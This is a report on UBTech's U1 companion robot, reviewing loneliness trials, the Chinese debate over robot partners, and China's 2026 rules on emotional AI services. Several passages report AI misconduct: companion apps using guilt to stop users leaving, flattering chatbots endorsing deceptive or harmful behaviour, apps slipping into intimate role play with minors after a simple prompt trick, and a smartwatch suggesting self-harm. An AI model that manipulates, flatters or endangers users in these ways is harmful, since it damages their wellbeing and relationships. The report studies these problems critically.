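Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to different kinds of topic. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This does not show that heavy use caused these differences,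 because participants chose how long to talk. The trial also could not compare using a chatbot with not using one, because every participant used one.

A much larger French trial made that comparison. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of adults to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that the sample numbered 12,365. Those who had the conversations found them pleasant but ended the month lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group.

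*Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) is the best test so far of whether adding daily AI conversation to ordinary lives reduces loneliness, and it found that it increased loneliness. The increase may be small, since the researchers calculated in their preregistered plan that they could detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations, which few individuals would notice. They also told participants to talk about personal matters whether or not they wanted to, and used text chatbots that were not necessarily designed for companionship, whereas U1 owners will have chosen their robot and paid a great deal for it.

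### Time with other people

A companion could also affect loneliness by changing how often its owner sees people. Participants in the French trial who talked to AI spent less time with friends and family and ate more meals alone. Fréget told Fortune that AI conversations might sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person less inclined to go out or call somebody.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after they could use AI again. Participants had used ChatGPT mostly for work and information, and some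 said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help.

An older person with a U1 could lose contact in the same way, for example by asking the robot how to cook a dish instead of ringing her daughter. Someone with nobody to ring would not lose contact this way. In the BOCCO emo trial, participants had about 37 contacts a month with friends and relatives before and after, and the control group's numbers were similar. The trial was so small, however, that it could have failed to detect a change of seven contacts a month in either direction.

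| Trial | Participants | Length | Loneliness at the end | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOCCO emo (Murayama and Takase) | 73 lonely older people | 4 weeks | Lower than without the robot | No clear change |
| Supportive chatbot (UBC) | 296 students | 2 weeks | Similar to keeping a journal | – |
| Companion chatbot (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*) | 183 people | 3 weeks | Similar to playing word games | No overall effect on relationships |
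| Daily personal chats with AI (Fréget and colleagues) | 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | Higher than without them | Less |
| Giving up AI (Zhao and colleagues) | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | Lower than with AI | More |

The trials conflict less than they seem to. The only one in the table that found a clear benefit from a machine enrolled people who were lonely and lived alone, and it gave them replies from humans. The others mostly studied people with active social lives, for whom time with a machine is more likely to replace time with other people.

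### Why surveys cannot settle the question

In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. The French research centre CRÉDOC found that 40 per cent of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes often or always feel alone, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else.

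Such a gap would appear even if AI had no effect on anybody. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of them try an AI friend, as do a quarter of the other 800. Of the 300 users, 100 (33 per cent) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14 per cent). If 20 of the lonely users then stopped being lonely because of the AI, 27 per cent of users would still be lonely, and a survey would still find more loneliness among users than non-users even though the product had helped.

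Following the same people over time helps show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse, but does not settle the question. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On one measure, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore increase each other, though the analysis was exploratory.

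In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily involved had lower well-being, which the researchers attributed mainly to spending less time with people in person. But they measured current chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so the result doesn't show whether users neglected friends for the app or turned to it after losing friends during the year.

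### What a body adds

A U1 costs far more than a chatbot mainly because it has a body, so it ought to reduce loneliness more than the same character on a phone. Experiments show that people respond more strongly to a robot in the room than to one on a screen. Jamy Li reviewed 33 such experiments in 2015 and found that people generally liked physically present robots more and were more easily persuaded by them. Most of these experiments involved short encounters and measured attention, trust and obedience rather than loneliness.

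Kidd and Breazeal's (2008) weight-loss study is the most useful comparison for the U1. They gave each of 45 participants a small robot coach with a moving head and eyes, a computer running the same conversations, or a paper diary. People kept recording their diet and exercise for about 51 days with the robot, 36 with the computer and 27 on paper. The robot's body kept people interested for longer, which matters for a companion, but the robot group did not lose more weight.

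A robot's body can also make the experience worse if it does not react to touch. Lee and colleagues found this in 2006 when they compared robots with on-screen versions of the same characters. They also found that lonely people responded more warmly to the characters than others did. The U1's skin senses touch, which should help, though a Pro that cannot move its arms in reply may frustrate some owners. In the Paro trial, the switched-off seal engaged residents too, which suggests that some of the comfort comes from having something to hold. UBTech would need to show that the U1's motors and language model add enough to justify their price.

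### Novelty and dependence

People tend to lose interest in home robots once they know what to expect. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed a talking robot rabbit in 70 homes for up to six months, and in 2017 they published a paper on why people rejected or abandoned it. Fernaeus and colleagues (2010) followed six families who had a robot dinosaur called Pleo for two to ten months. The families played with it eagerly at first but later only occasionally, often to show it to visitors, and keeping it charged was a nuisance.

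These machines could say little, whereas a U1 can discuss anything and remember last week's conversation. New York State reported in 2023 that users of ElliQ, a talking robot for older people, still interacted with it more than 30 times a day on average, so some older people keep using such a robot. But that average may leave out people who returned theirs. An owner's interest in the U1 will probably last longer than a family's interest in a toy, but no long-term study of a comparable robot shows how much longer.

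For a minority, dependence is the more likely problem. In the study of Character.AI users, people who had used the app intensively at the start were more likely to use it for company and confide in it a year later. Dependence does not seem to be the usual outcome, though. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using the app. After the trial that compared a chatbot with word games, people were more likely to keep playing the games than to keep using the chatbot. The students who had talked to Sam were also less likely to continue than those who had texted each other.

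The design of the machine affects this risk. De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt, and that this kept people talking. The U1 can start a conversation by itself, so UBTech could make it encourage its owner to visit a friend or complain when its owner leaves. Users in London and Osaka who tried a companion robot with a language model worried that it could replace human contact, according to the scoping review. They also complained about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation.

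### What a U1 owner can expect

On this evidence, a U1 will probably make many owners feel less lonely for a while after a good conversation, if it replies promptly and its face does not put them off. A lonely older person living alone may also be slightly less lonely after a month. The 3.1-point benefit of BOCCO emo is a reasonable upper guess for that average effect, because human staff wrote that robot's replies. For an owner who already sees friends regularly, the most likely long-term effect is close to zero, with some risk of harm if the robot takes up time they would have spent with people.

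The battery should matter little, because BOCCO emo's users averaged only 5.5 exchanges a day and a Pro can talk while plugged in. The lack of household skills may matter more. People keep using a washing machine after the novelty fades because it does a chore, but they will keep using a robot that only talks only if they still enjoy talking to it. Reminders about medicine and appointments give the robot some practical use, and participants in Japan valued them, but a much cheaper device can also provide them.

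The price also makes human company a serious alternative. At an assumed wage of 50 yuan an hour, the 169,800 yuan for a Pro would pay a visitor for

169,800 / 50 ≈ 3,400 hours,

or an hour a day for more than nine years. Some people would prefer the robot because it is available at three in the morning or because they find strangers tiring. But the student trial found that even text messages from a stranger did more against loneliness than a chatbot built to be an ideal friend.

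### A trial of the U1

To test UBTech's claim, researchers could recruit lonely adults who live alone and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would get a U1 Pro. Another would get the same character on a tablet, with the same voice, language model and memory. A third would receive regular calls from a volunteer, and the fourth would wait and be offered a robot at the end. Comparing loneliness in the robot and tablet groups would show what the body adds, and comparing the tablet and waiting groups would show what the conversation adds. The third group's results would show whether calls from a person reduce loneliness more than either device does.

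*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL) (2025)*, a registered trial in long-term care, similarly compares the small wheeled robot LOVOT in its normal active mode with a LOVOT that sits still and responds only to touch, and with no robot. A switched-off or silent U1 would likewise test the effect of the body alone, though many people might not want a motionless human figure in their living room.

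The number of participants depends on the smallest benefit worth finding. On the scale from 20 to 80, scores have a standard deviation of about 10, so a three-point difference is 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, each group needs

15.7 / 0.3² ≈ 174 people.

If a fifth of participants dropped out, as Fréget and colleagues assumed in their plan, the researchers would need to recruit 218 people per group, or 872 in all. The 218 robots would cost about 37 million yuan at list price, less than 2 per cent of UBTech's 2025 revenue, and the waiting group could use them afterwards. Detecting an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found would take about 1,570 people per group, which is impractical with robots at this price.

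The trial should last at least six months, and preferably a year, so that the novelty has time to fade. Researchers would measure loneliness at the start and after one, three, six and twelve months. Participants would answer short prompts at random times of day, to detect momentary relief, and keep diaries of meals eaten alone and meetings with other people. The robots' logs would record how often people used them. The analysis should include everyone, even people who stop using the robot after a month, because leaving them out would bias the results toward people who like it.

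At the end of the trial, the researchers could switch the robots off for two weeks, much as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT, and offer support to anyone who found this distressing. If owners became lonelier than they had been before the trial, that would be a sign of dependence. If they were less lonely and saw more people without the robot, it had probably been replacing human company.

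## The debate in China about robots and relationships

The U1 comes as a handsome man or a beautiful woman, and only adults may buy it, so many people in China asked whether UBTech was selling artificial lovers. The company denied this on 6 July 2026. Critics also worried more broadly that people who get used to an agreeable machine will become less willing to put up with each other. Others saw the U1 as welcome company for the millions of Chinese who live alone.

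### From the presale to the autumn

People began talking about the U1 as a romantic partner in early June, when the public had seen the robot only in pictures and videos. Zhou Jian's most popular video showed the male U1 in a fitted suit and gold-rimmed glasses, and the female one having make-up applied. By 13 June, social-media users were calling the robots "robot male models" and "cyber girlfriends", 每日经济新闻 reported. A fan of otome games, which are romance games for women, told the newspaper that a U1 with a game character's face would sell extremely well at about 100,000 yuan.

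A notice on UBTech's website that only adults could buy the robot added to the debate. Many readers connected it with the similar notices shops put on sex toys, though rules due in July that prohibit virtual partners for minors could also explain it. 顾 asked why a product for older people and psychological support needed to look so glamorous.

The room laughed when reporters asked Zhou after the launch on 30 June whether UBTech would work with otome game companies and whether the robot was waterproof, according to 赵 (2026), in *不做家务、只陪聊天，最高99万元的仿生机器人真要进家了*. UBTech stressed that the U1 has no sexual function.

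南方+ ran a headline the same day about Zhou's response to people who called the U1 a "silicone doll". Zhou's case for the human look was that it reduces the distance between people and machines, so that a robot at home feels less like a device and more like company. He said the aim was neither to pass for a real person nor to create a curiosity, as 罗镇昊 (2026) reported in *靠“硅胶娃娃”破圈，优必选急了？*

Zhou had been less clear in January. When the Chinese business outlet LatePost asked him whether such a robot was a toy or a sex robot, he said he did not want to make merely a sex robot. Luo Zhenhao (罗镇昊) took this to mean that sex was part of the plan. That is a possible reading of "merely", but the robot UBTech launched does not support it.

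The launch trended on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Reuters reported talk there of "cyber boyfriends" as well as "cyber girlfriends", in a story carried by The Express Tribune as *China's UBTech launches AI-powered lifelike companion robots* (2026). Some users compared the robot's price with a bride price, the money that a groom's family traditionally gives the bride's. A 2020 survey by Tencent put the average bride price at about 69,000 yuan, so a U1 Pro costs roughly two and a half times that. In *硅胶娃娃+AI，优必选就想卖宅男88万*, 谢 (2026) collected harsher jokes, including one user's description of the U1 as an inflatable doll running Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot.

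During the first week of July, people began complaining about the robots' battery life, price and ethics as well as their appearance. An industry appeal followed on 4 July, and UBTech replied about partners two days later. On 27 July, the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, published one of the most detailed criticisms, by 艾. By September, most news about the U1 was about late deliveries. Few robots were in homes, so neither side had gained much new evidence about how people live with them.

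### What posts and surveys can show

Global Times quoted three social-media users. One welcomed the arrival of personal robots. A woman on Xiaohongshu, an app popular with young urban women, said she would gladly buy a companion that could remind her to take medicine and call for help when she was ill. The third asked why people would pay a fortune for an endlessly gentle machine but leave a real relationship at the first sign of friction.

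Such posts show which arguments were circulating but not how many people agreed with them. People without strong opinions rarely post, jokes spread more easily than mild approval, and journalists pick the most quotable comments.

Several of the interested people whom reporters quoted were women, which casts doubt on the common assumption, which 谢 suggested in his headline, that UBTech wanted to sell the robots to stay-at-home men. These women include the otome fan, the woman on Xiaohongshu and a 40-year-old player of otome games in Hangzhou who calls herself Bantang ("half sugar"). 谢丹颖 (2026) reported in Zhejiang Daily's *你会买个“赛博伴侣”回家吗* that Bantang, who lives alone, had paid the 3,000-yuan deposit but began to hesitate when she saw the price. A few interviews cannot show how many buyers are women.

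The orders are also weak evidence of public attitudes, because a product can sell out even if nearly everybody dislikes it or has no interest in it. Chinese newspapers put the number of single adults at about 282 million. Even if each of the 13,361 orders came from a different single adult, only about one in 21,000 single adults would have ordered the robot.

Surveys are better evidence than posts, but none of the surveys 谢 and 艾 cite measured whether Chinese adults would accept a robot like the U1 as a partner.

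| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, on marriage | 1,486 people aged 20 to 45 | 52.76% no longer consider marriage a necessary part of life |
| Humanoid robots, early 2026 | 1,502 people | 53.1% most want a robot that does chores |
| Chinese students, 2025 | School-age users of AI | Nearly half turn to AI with their troubles; over 20% say they want to chat only with AI |
| Tidio, United States | More than 1,200 people | 48% of men and 33% of women are open to a robot companion |

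The survey on humanoids is the most relevant to the U1, because it suggests that most people want a kind of help the robot cannot give. Its respondents were probably more interested in robots than the general public, since 90.7 per cent said they followed the development of humanoids. The Shanghai result shows that many people feel free not to marry, but some of them may want a human partner without marrying. The student survey concerns chatbots and an age group UBTech does not sell to.

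A useful survey would give a random sample of adults an accurate description of the U1, including its price and the fact that the Pro cannot walk. It would ask them separately about using one themselves, a parent using one and a spouse using one, because people may well approve of a robot for a widowed father but object to one for a husband.

### "Not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner"

UBTech told 澎湃新闻 on 6 July that the robot was meant for emotional companionship, which it said the state encourages, and was "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner". The claim of official support has some basis, since two Chinese ministries began a pilot programme for eldercare robots in 2025. But support for robots that help older people does not necessarily extend to a glamorous robot for single adults.

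But in the January interview, Zhou had said that people would be able to play games, watch series and even fall in love with their robots, according to 罗镇昊. After the launch, he did not rule out making otome characters, and said that many owners of leading ones had already approached UBTech. These characters appeal to players because they act as their boyfriends, so if UBTech sold a robot version of one, it would struggle to claim that romance was only in the buyer's imagination.

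UBTech named the launch event "Love is eternal" and showed a robot waltzing with a man. *Chinese Tech Company Reveals Robot Companions For Sale* (Kenney, 2026) describes the company's AI-generated demonstration videos, in which one robot holds the viewer's hand and another plays on a beach with its owner. According to 谢, UBTech promised in its slogan that the robots would be good-looking, understand the user and come whenever called.

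In UBTech's defence, love includes love within a family. The launch had a scene with a grandfather and his medicine, and the company promised robots to bereaved parents. A U1 bought for an older mother would be a companion without being a romantic partner. UBTech can reasonably say that romance is not the robot's only purpose, or even its main one. But the company's flat denial is not convincing, because the robot's looks, the videos and Zhou's own words all suggest romance.

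UBTech could make the product more consistent with the company's denial by giving the standard U1 a more ordinary appearance, programming it to decline declarations of love, and turning down the otome characters. It would probably lose some of its keenest customers as a result.

### Would people come to expect compliance?

Bai Huiren, who teaches philosophy at Zhejiang University, raised a broader objection in his interview with Gu. Current companion robots recognise emotions and produce suitable replies but have no feelings themselves. If many people formed close relationships with them, he argued, they could come to see compliance as the ideal of intimacy and lose the ability to deal with differences. They would avoid quarrels and misunderstandings but miss the chance to grow through them.

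Zhou has advertised the quality that worries Bai. He said a robot won't tell you that you are annoying and will join in whatever you want to play, Zhejiang Daily reported. AFP, in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle, also reported that the robots were marketed as "always loyal" companions.

The best reply to Bai is that people have different expectations of different relationships. Dog owners enjoy a pet's devotion without expecting it from their spouses. A U1 owner knows that the robot is a machine, and may find it easier to be patient with a difficult relative after a calm evening with it.

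Research on chatbots gives Bai some support. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 AI systems and reported in *Science* in 2026 that the systems endorsed users' behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. The systems endorsed it in nearly half of cases involving deception or harm. The researchers also found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

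That is close to the mechanism Bai describes, but the experiments measured what people intended after short conversations and did not follow couples or friends for years. Bai's prediction is therefore plausible for people who use a companion heavily, but nobody has shown it for users in general.

The result also suggests a remedy, because flattery comes from training that developers can change. After its owner quarrels with her sister, a less compliant U1 could ask how the sister might describe the argument. Some buyers would like this robot less because it would be less soothing. Bai's objection therefore applies to one way of designing companions, and UBTech could choose a different one.

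Bai also doubts that a companion needs to look human. He pointed out that pets and plants can give steady emotional support, and said robots are given a human form for commercial reasons and because people understand it easily. The trials of BOCCO emo and the robot seal Paro support him, since both robots engaged people without a human face. Zhou's claim that a human likeness brings robots closer to people hasn't been tested for the U1, and its stiff face could have the opposite effect.

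### Obedience and gendered bodies

艾 objects to the robots' bodies as well as their behaviour. She reports that UBTech told its designers to consider the female robot's waist-to-hip ratio and to outline the male one's abdominal muscles. The male robot resembles the domineering chief executive of Chinese romance fiction, and the female one wears tight clothes. In her view, buyers get an attractive body that cannot leave, resist or ask for anything. She fears that people who get used to complete control at home will find it harder to have an equal relationship with a real partner.

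At the launch, 赵 saw visitors touch a seated female robot in very short shorts more than any other robot on display. Staff asked people not to touch the faces because the make-up would rub off. This is one reporter's observation in a crowded room, and visitors may simply have been curious about a new material. But it does show that the clothes and pose drew attention to the body, which UBTech could easily have avoided.

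Defenders can reply that shop mannequins, film stars and game characters also have idealised bodies, and that UBTech idealises men as well as women. They can also argue that an attractive robot doesn't make its owner disrespectful, and that no person suffers when a machine obeys. Research on violent video games is a reason to be cautious about claims that such robots affect their owners' character. In a 2019 study of about 1,000 British teenagers, Przybylski and Weinstein found no link between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour.

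However, studies of games settle little about life with a robot, because a game character disappears when the player switches off the screen, while a U1 sits in the living room, answers to a name and feels almost like a person to the touch. 艾's argument is strongest for robots that are both attractive and obedient, because an owner could practise treating a realistic woman or man as somebody whose wishes never count. Researchers could test this by asking the partners and friends of U1 owners, before delivery and a year later, how the owners handle disagreement.

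### Company, choice and profit

Supporters of companion robots focus on people who already lack company. The woman on Xiaohongshu wanted a companion that would never betray or abandon her, which suggests she was comparing the robot with people who might. Someone like her gains little from hearing that a good marriage is better than a machine. People in the industry told Zhejiang Daily that companion robots offer a "fourth relationship", different from those with people, pets and tools, and that it suits people who enjoy being alone and do not want to be judged.

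Adults are also free to choose a companion that others find strange, just as they are free to live alone or spend their savings on a sports car, and buying a U1 does not obviously harm anybody else. This is a strong argument against a ban, but it depends on buyers knowing what they are getting. Someone who buys a Pro expecting the moving, affectionate robot in the generated videos has not made an informed choice, because the Pro cannot lift its arms.

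艾 replies that the loneliest people are also the easiest to exploit, because the company can earn more as they become more dependent. But companies also profit from glasses and hearing aids, which people depend on all day. The risk of exploitation depends on whether UBTech earns more when its customers are better off or when they are more attached.

Zhou's business plan makes this a practical concern. He told reporters that a robot could learn in conversation that its owner likes the singer Jay Chou, and then mention a concert listed on a ticketing site. It could also detect that the owner usually wears dark T-shirts and suggest a white one, Zhao reported. Zhou cares more about continuing income from such suggestions than about the profit on each robot. A recommendation from a trusted companion is hard to recognise as advertising, and the robot would detect when its owner was feeling low.

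Tan Min added that emotional AI models lack data and that UBTech was addressing this by putting robots into use and learning from real interactions. That fits poorly with the company's assurance that it trains on simulated people. A clear promise not to advertise in private conversations or take training data from them would answer much of 艾's criticism, but UBTech would lose part of the income that Zhou expects.

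### Marriage, births and care of the old

The debate is sharper in China because fewer people are marrying and having children while the population ages. About 6.1 million couples registered marriages in 2024, fewer than half as many as in 2013, although the number recovered somewhat in 2025. Births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to fewer than 8 million in 2025. The government wants to reverse both trends, so a robot that might replace a husband or wife is a matter of national policy as well as private life.

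Newspapers supported their articles with large population figures, some of which do not add up. 艾 cites a statistical yearbook for more than 125 million one-person households, which she says made up 19.5 per cent of all households in 2024. Together, these numbers would mean that China had

125 million / 0.195 ≈ 640 million households.

The figure of 125 million matches the 2020 census, which counted about 494 million family households in all. That makes the share 25 per cent. The 19.5 per cent figure probably comes from a different survey.

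The number of single people also depends on the definition. Xie (谢) gives 240 million for those aged 15 and over, which includes many teenagers below China's legal marriage age of 22 for men and 20 for women. Zhejiang Daily gives 282 million single adults. Neither figure measures how many of these people are lonely.

Zhou put the unmet demand for emotional company even higher, at 400 to 500 million, according to 证券时报's *优必选创始人周剑：情绪陪伴市场有4亿至5亿需求量仍未满足*. The two groups in UBTech's English release, adults living alone and older people whose children have left home, total at most 208 million. The figure reaches 400 million only if all 282 million single adults are added to the 118 million older people and every one of them needs more company.

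Most of these people cannot afford the robot. Single people aged 25 to 40 spend an average of 5,380 yuan a month in total, according to Zhejiang Daily, and a Pro costs more than they spend in two and a half years. China also has about 35 million more men than women. Many of the men who cannot find a wife are poor and live in the countryside, so they are unlikely to be able to afford the robot, even though they have some of the strongest reasons to want a companion.

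Critics link companion machines to the falling birth rate. A 2025 study by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Psychology found that young people were less willing to have children when they saw AI robots as a substitute for human emotional support, 艾 reported. But births had been falling for years before chatbots became popular, and there are far too few U1s to affect the birth rate. Even if every order announced in June prevented one birth, the total would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's births. Cheap chatbots reach far more people, so any effect would come mainly from them.

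艾 also compares easy companionship with John Calhoun's "Universe 25", an experiment in which mice with unlimited food and water eventually stopped breeding and withdrew from each other. The comparison is weak because Calhoun blamed crowding and too much unwanted contact, whereas a person alone with a robot has too little. Her figures on isolation in Japan, including nearly 77,000 people who died alone at home in 2025, are more relevant. They show how serious isolation can become, but it became a problem in Japan long before lifelike companions went on sale.

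A robot for an elderly parent can ease the children's conscience as well as keep the parent company. After decades of the one-child policy, many couples have four ageing parents and no brothers or sisters to share the work of caring for them. Since 2013, Chinese law has required adults who live apart from their parents to visit or contact them often. A U1 could help a parent by filling the hours between visits, but it could leave her lonelier if her children used it as a reason to come less often.

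### The last days of human labour

Zhou's remark about work at the launch caused a separate argument. He told the audience to cherish their last days as "oxen and horses", Chinese slang for overworked employees, and said those days might end in five, ten or twenty years. He added that people in their twenties feel tired now, but in twenty years they might want a job and find that robots do everything. Evin (2026) quoted the passage in *珍惜作为“牛马”的最后光阴？* and accused him of stoking anxiety.

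In context, Zhou was describing how robots could free people from drudgery. He said that human bodies are poorly suited to long labour and that nobody studies for 18 years to repeat dull tasks. Zhao took the warning as a joke. In March, Zhou had said that robots would mainly replace workers in harsh jobs that are hard to fill, leaving people free for art and philosophy. Evin accepted that Zhou probably meant well, but blamed UBTech's public relations staff for letting him say it.

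The joke was riskier because many young people were already out of work. In August 2025, the unemployment rate among city dwellers aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 18.9 per cent. Zhou has also suggested that people might one day live partly on dividends from robots, but people who fear losing their jobs can't be sure they would own any robots. Many adults also regularly meet other people through work. If robots took their jobs, some would lose company as well as wages, and so have more reason to want the companion robot Zhou was launching.

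### Reactions abroad

Foreign journalists repeated much of the Chinese discussion but paid less attention to the company's conduct. In South Korea, which has one of the world's lowest birth rates, the news site iNews24 called the U1 a "lover robot" in June and joked that it would end the pressure to marry. CNN Indonesia's *China Jual Robot Humanoid Buat Jadi 'Obat' Kesepian* (2026) presented it as a "cure" for loneliness, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

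Kenney, writing for an American technology site, found the adults-only rule suspicious, as many Chinese readers had. The Taiwanese trade press treated the launch as a test of the Chinese public, as in Li's (2026) *Ubtech's U1 companion robots test whether China is ready for AI intimacy*. Writers in China were more divided about whether robots like the U1 should spread. 顾萌萌 (2026), in *机器人越来越像人，我们准备好了吗？*, thought they would inevitably enter ordinary homes and wanted the country to agree on rules first.

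## The rules that apply to the U1

China already had rules for AI companions when UBTech launched the U1. The government published these rules, the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They almost certainly cover the U1. Adults may have an AI companion, but companies face limits on encouraging dependence, serving children and using private conversations. UBTech has said little publicly about how it complies.

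### Which services the Measures cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with four other central government departments (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Those departments are responsible for economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated all 32 articles of the Measures into Japanese.

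Article 2 covers AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship and support. Customer service, work assistants, teaching and research are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

The Measures do not mention robots. The draft of December 2025 applied to "products or services" and the final text only to "services", so UBTech could argue that it sells a machine. But the Pro and the Lite almost certainly send harder questions to a model on remote servers, and buyers can talk to the same character in the UWORLD app. Both are services in the ordinary sense. The Measures would less clearly cover a robot that ran its model entirely on board, though its maker would still be offering the companionship that Article 2 describes.

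The same robot may fall outside the rules when it is used for work. If a Pro at one of Yongda's dealerships answers a customer's questions about cars and never sees the customer again, it has no continuing emotional interaction with anyone.

It is less clear who has to comply. The draft defined a provider as any organisation or person that uses AI to offer such a service, but the final text does not define the term. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董慧娟 and 汪彬, 2026) criticises this gap and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. If a dealer rented out U1s that ran on UBTech's software, for example, both companies might count as providers.

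Some large companies withdrew from this kind of service before the rules took effect. According to *AI陪伴市场“分化”* (互联网江湖, 2026), the companies behind the chatbots Doubao and Qwen announced that they would close the chatbots' "agent" features on 15 July, and many observers linked this to the Measures. UBTech was promoting the U1 at the same time.

### Notices, dependence and leaving

Under Article 18, a company must make it clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. The person who bought a U1 knows this, but a visitor who sees it across a dim room may not, and someone with dementia may forget. A spoken introduction or a visible label would help both.

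The company must also remind users to watch the time whenever they have used the service continuously for more than two hours. It can give the reminder in conversation, which suits a robot without a screen. Continuous use is hard to define for the U1 because the robot listens without a wake word. If listening counted as use, a plugged-in Pro that was on from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. would have to give seven reminders a day. Counting only conversation would make more sense.

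Article 8 deals with dependence more directly, prohibiting excessive flattery and encouraging emotional dependence or addiction, "harming users' real relationships". The wording doesn't make clear whether a company breaks the rule only if the harm occurs. If so, a regulator would have to show that a particular robot damaged a user's relationships, which is hard to prove even in a large trial. Article 10 is easier to apply because it concerns the company's aims. Providers may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service, and a regulator could look for such goals in design documents and sales targets.

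Zhou Jian's promise of a robot that never finds its owner annoying does not by itself break the rules. His plan for shopping suggestions is riskier, because Article 8 also bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Mentioning a concert by a singer the owner likes is probably acceptable, but recommending an expensive purchase because the robot has detected that the owner is lonely could well break the rule.

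Article 19 also requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks it to, including by voice, and forbids it from prolonging the conversation to delay them. A U1 that answered "goodnight" with "Already? I'll be lonely" would break this rule. The article does not specify how long the robot must then stay quiet, which matters because the U1 can start conversations itself. If UBTech ends the service altogether, Article 20 requires it to tell users in advance where possible, but does not require it to keep their robots working.

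In June, 陈松青 (Chen Songqing), the technology company founder who had guessed at the U1's software design, suggested similar safeguards. 羊城晚报's *仅限成年人购买及使用* (2026) reports that he recommended telling users they are talking to an AI, advising them on how long to use it and avoiding overly humanlike conversations late at night. The Measures include the first two but have no special rule for late at night, when a lonely owner may be most likely to talk for hours.

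### When a user is in danger

Companies must ask users to register and provide their age and details such as a guardian or emergency contact. If a user becomes extremely distressed, the AI must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, Article 13 requires the company to intervene and promptly inform the guardian or emergency contact.

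A U1 could notice a crisis that a phone app would miss, because it sees and hears its owner at home. But false alarms would be an even bigger problem with emergencies than with everyday distress, because emergencies are much rarer. If one conversation in 10,000 involved a danger to life, a robot that classified 99 per cent of conversations correctly would raise about 100 false alarms for each real emergency. UBTech could reduce the false alarms by having the robot ask a direct question before it contacts anybody, since the duty applies only when the signs are clear.

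The robot also needs an internet connection to reach the contact, and its replies to the user in the meantime must be safe. 互联网江湖 cites a Chinese smartwatch that suggested suicide or self-harm to a user who had asked what to do about boredom. Article 8 bans output that encourages either.

Article 15 requires clear risk warnings for older users and prompt answers to their requests for help. If UBTech's promised "structured psychological support services" count as health care, Article 31 makes them subject to the health authorities' rules as well.

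### Children and sexual content

Providers may not offer virtual relatives or partners to anyone under 18, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other humanlike interaction to children under 14 (CGTN, 2026). They must also build a minors' mode with time limits and guardian controls, and take effective steps to identify young users. When they identify one, they must switch to that mode or take other measures that national rules allow.

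UBTech permits only adults to buy or use the U1, but a visiting grandchild, for example, may still talk to the robot every weekend. Article 14 makes no exception for products meant only for adults. A robot that refuses to talk to children would still have to recognise them, though UBTech might argue that it needs no separate mode for them.

Phone apps have struggled with this. *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (何, 2026) reported a test of ten companion apps shortly before the rules began. All ten had a minors' mode, but only two checked users' identity and none fully blocked intimate role play. Some characters refused a romance at first, then accepted it when the tester typed that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. A month after the rules began, *AI陪伴新规满月* (新京报, 2026) described a girl in her last year of middle school who had three adult accounts and one minors' account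 on the same app. The adult accounts offered mostly love stories and had no time limit.

UBTech could use the U1's cameras and microphones to estimate a speaker's age without relying on an account. But these estimates can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so UBTech would have to restrict some adults or let some minors through. Checking faces also means processing children's biometric data, and Article 17 requires a guardian's consent for personal data from children under 14.

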